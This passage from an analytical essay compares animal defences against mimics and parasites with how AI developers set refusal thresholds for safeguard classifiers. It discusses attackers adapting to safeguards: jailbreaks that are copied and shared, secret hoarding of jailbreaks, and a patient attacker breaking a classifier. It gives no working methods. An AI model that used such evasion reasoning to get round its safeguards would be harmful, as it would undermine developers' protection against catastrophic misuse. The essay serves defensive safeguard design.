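Regulators could correct these distortions, but they would have to estimate K themselves, and the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for research that never happened. Regulators may also react out of proportion to the harm, as they did with the export controls on Fable 5 if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor. A developer that expects this has reason to prevent the errors that alarm officials, which may not be the most harmful ones.

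An animal's survival is at least some evidence that its recognition threshold strikes a reasonable balance. The argument is weaker for an AI threshold that has lasted, because a developer can keep a bad one for years if the people it harms have no way to change it.

Even for animals, the evidence from survival is imperfect. In Sheehan and Reeve's game-theory model, a discriminating animal's accuracy often doesn't depend on what it has at stake, so it may make frequent mistakes even when they do it considerable harm.

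An animal's decisions also affect one another, which the standard formula leaves out. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that more predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous sign of danger, the opposite of the usual prediction. A mouse surrounded by predators would starve if it hid at every rustle. A chatbot that refuses one request can still answer the next, so in this respect the standard formula may suit a safeguard better than it suits a mouse.

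### Learning about a disaster that has never happened

Natural selection sets thresholds through repeated losses. When cuckoos were common at Wicken Fen, reed warblers that handled foreign eggs badly had fewer young, and this could happen every summer. The species survived because each mistake destroyed only one pair's brood. A developer cannot tune safeguards this way against a weapon that kills millions, because even one such loss would be too many.

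The developer also can't learn much from the absence of catastrophes. Suppose it wants to know whether a missed attack has a 1 in 1 million or a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to catastrophe. After 100,000 missed attacks, which would take more than 4 billion requests in the running example, the chance of having seen no catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Seeing none therefore does little to distinguish the two cases, even though they imply cost ratios that differ by a factor of ten and thresholds 0.77 apart.

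Animals do badly against new threats too. Ruiz-Raya and Soler note that some North American birds rarely reject the eggs of parasitic cowbirds, because they met the parasite too recently to have evolved the ability to recognise its eggs. A developer facing its first serious biological attack may be more like these birds than like the warblers at Wicken Fen.

An animal can also learn during its own lifetime, but standard signal detection theory assumes the observer already knows the right threshold, as Sherratt and O'Neill (2023) point out in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*. They showed 36 volunteers a series of 50 grey circles. Volunteers earned a point for accepting a good circle, lost a point for accepting a bad one, and earned nothing for rejecting any circle. The shade gave a clue to which circles were good, but nobody told the volunteers this.

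A model that assumed the volunteers used the best threshold from the start predicted their choices poorly. The most accurate model assumed that a volunteer's chance of accepting a circle rises smoothly with the payoff they expect from experience, instead of jumping at a fixed threshold.

The volunteers found out whether a circle was good only if they accepted it, so someone who rejected too many would learn too little to correct the mistake. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* describes a similar problem in a model of a fox that digs into burrows, where it may find a rabbit or a badger. A fox that wrongly believes badgers are common digs less often, so it takes longer to discover its mistake than a fox that wrongly believes they are rare.

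A developer that refuses everything on a subject also learns little from doing so, but unlike the fox, it doesn't learn much from answering either. The fox knows at once when it has dug up a badger, whereas a developer whose chatbot answers an attacker usually sees an ordinary conversation and never learns what the attacker did next.

Red-team exercises give developers artificial losses to learn from. Developers can use them to measure how many attacks get through, but not how often a dangerous answer leads to a real disaster, which is the part of K that matters most here. They have to estimate that from the steps an attacker would still need to complete, and experts can disagree widely about each step.

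The difficulty is greatest for rare catastrophes. Fraud and ordinary malware cause losses often enough for investigators to trace some of them, so a developer can adjust those safeguards from experience, much as animals do. The lesson about moving the threshold as attacks become rarer also still applies, but for a catastrophic weapon the developer has to rely on an estimate of K that has not been tested against past losses.

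### One model serves millions of users

Animal defences vary even within one nest. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* cites a finding that workers outside the nest are significantly more aggressive than those inside, and that ants more readily recognise foreign ants from neighbouring colonies, which workers outside the nest often meet. According to Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues, the leading explanation of how honeybees divide their work is that individual bees respond to the same cue at different thresholds. The most sensitive bees take on a task first, leaving the others free for other tasks.

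Ruiz-Raya and Soler explain that some host species have also evolved several egg types, which makes their eggs harder for a parasite to copy. A cuckoo whose egg closely matches one female's clutch may fail at the next nest. Similarly, a robber bee that smells enough like one colony to get past its guards may still smell wrong at another hive.

By contrast, a developer often serves millions of users with the same model and classifiers, so a jailbreak that works for one attacker will probably work for anyone who copies it. If half the attackers in the running example copied a method that always succeeded, missed attacks would rise from 23 to about 62 per million requests, and the total loss would more than double.

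Average error rates are less reassuring when attackers share a method. If each of 100 attackers has an independent 23% chance of success, about 23 will succeed. If they all use the same method, which has a 23% chance of working, either all will succeed or none will. The average is the same, but a safeguard that has performed well for months could suddenly fail almost completely.

A single system is also easier to repair. Each warbler has to learn its own eggs, and each colony has its own odour, but Anthropic could protect every Fable user at once by retraining one classifier. The harm from a shared jailbreak therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer finds out about it.

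A developer could imitate the animals by running several different classifiers and assigning each request to one of them at random. A copied method would then fail more often on the first attempt. But an attacker who could keep trying would probably reach a classifier that the method beats, so random assignment would help most where the developer also limited the number of attempts.

This contrast has exceptions. AI companies use different safeguards, and some set different thresholds for verified users. Variety among animals also doesn't always provide a second line of defence, since bees inside a hive are less likely than the guards at the entrance to reject an intruder.

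### Attackers who plan and share what they learn

Adaptive attackers and mimics both change in response to the defence. But a cuckoo can't study a warbler's behaviour and redesign its egg, or tell other cuckoos which design worked. Cuckoo eggs improve over generations, as cuckoos whose eggs are better copies leave more young.

In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model of sexual deception, a mimic changes only in ways that immediately increase its fitness, so mimicry may never start if a slightly better copy is still too poor to fool anyone. A human attacker doesn't have this limitation. The attacker who needed 100 hours to break Anthropic's exchange classifier could keep going through many failures because he expected to succeed in the end. A safeguard that makes the first steps towards a good disguise useless will therefore only delay a patient attacker, even though the same obstacle may permanently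 prevent mimicry.

An attacker who finds a jailbreak can also keep it secret until it is most valuable, whereas a cuckoo that is ready to lay gains little by holding back its disguise. Detected attacks could therefore fall because attackers are saving their best methods, which undermines the advice to loosen a threshold when attacks seem rarer. A developer that follows that advice needs evidence about why attacks fell.

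Sheehan and Reeve mention the "life-dinner" principle, which says that prey often put more effort into escaping than predators put into catching them, because the prey risks its life and the predator risks only a meal. A developer can't assume it will be the more motivated side, because it divides its attention among millions of requests, while an attacker may spend weeks on the one answer he wants.

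Some animal parasites make it riskier for hosts to reject their eggs. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe great spotted cuckoos that destroy the clutches of magpies that have thrown out cuckoo eggs. The magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs in later breeding attempts. Brown-headed cowbirds do something similar to prothonotary warblers. But each host learns from its own losses, while one person can publish a jailbreak that thousands of others can use the same day.

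### Do the animals add anything?

A sceptic could accept the whole analysis of safeguards and still say that the animals add nothing to it. The threshold formula comes from statistics and applies equally well to airport passengers. Axelsson explained the base-rate problem with a medical test and a computer network, and Dalvi and colleagues modelled adaptive spammers without mentioning cuckoos. Reeve himself, as Suarez and colleagues describe it, applied a signal detection framework to animals, so his version may give engineers only what biology had borrowed from their field.

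The animal evidence couldn't overturn the formula either. If the Sheffield guards had become more lenient when robbers arrived, biologists would have looked for something the model had left out, such as a change in the cues, and developers still shouldn't have loosened a safeguard as a result. Because the animal evidence wouldn't change a decision about safeguards whichever way it came out, it can't be a reason for making that decision.

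Spam filters and fraud detectors are also closer comparisons. The people they are built to stop plan and share methods, and their operators process large numbers of cases. These systems are probably the best place to start learning how adaptive attackers behave.

The best reply is that animals show what happens to real guards, while decision theory describes what an ideal one should do. Honeybees and warblers shift their thresholds using very little information. Cuckoos and their hosts have been adapting to each other for far longer than people have been attacking chatbots. Some animals also keep tolerating mistakes because preventing them would do more harm.

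The threshold shifts are the best-tested part of this reply, but they add the least. They show that a simple decision-maker can move its threshold in the right direction without knowing the exact attack rate. That is mildly encouraging, though the Sheffield guards seem to have shifted their thresholds much less than the formula required. Scharf and colleagues also suggest that an animal might update its threshold after each encounter, so a chance run of intruders would make it stricter. If so, a developer could make the same mistake after a cluster of incidents, but this risk is already familiar from ordinary statistics.

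Studying coevolution offers more, because game theory allows many outcomes and observation can show which ones occur. It also draws attention to moves that the threshold formula leaves out, such as hosts making their own eggs harder to copy or parasites punishing hosts that reject. But the evidence isn't always strong. For instance, laying more uniform eggs might help hosts find a foreign one, though Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe the experimental evidence that hosts have evolved to do this as mixed. The outcomes may also depend on evolution being slow and unplanned, unlike the way human attackers adapt.

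The comparison is weakest for tolerated errors. Sheehan and Reeve's model suggests that poor recognition can be stable if the mimic gains much more from confusion than the target gains from recognition. This may explain why some birds raise parasites' chicks and why males feed young that other males have fathered. It is also a useful warning against assuming that every persistent error is an oversight. But a magpie that accepts a cuckoo's egg risks its own brood, whereas a developer that tolerates missed attacks puts other people at risk, and the magpie's example can't show that those people should accept the risk.

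The sceptic is right that the rules for setting a threshold can be justified without animals. Animal research is useful mainly as a source of problems to check for. Lorenzi's parasitised wasps made more errors of both kinds when the theory predicted a simple shift in threshold, and some hosts accept eggs that they have evidently recognised as foreign. A careful engineer could have thought of either possibility without studying animals, but both surprised biologists who already knew the theory.
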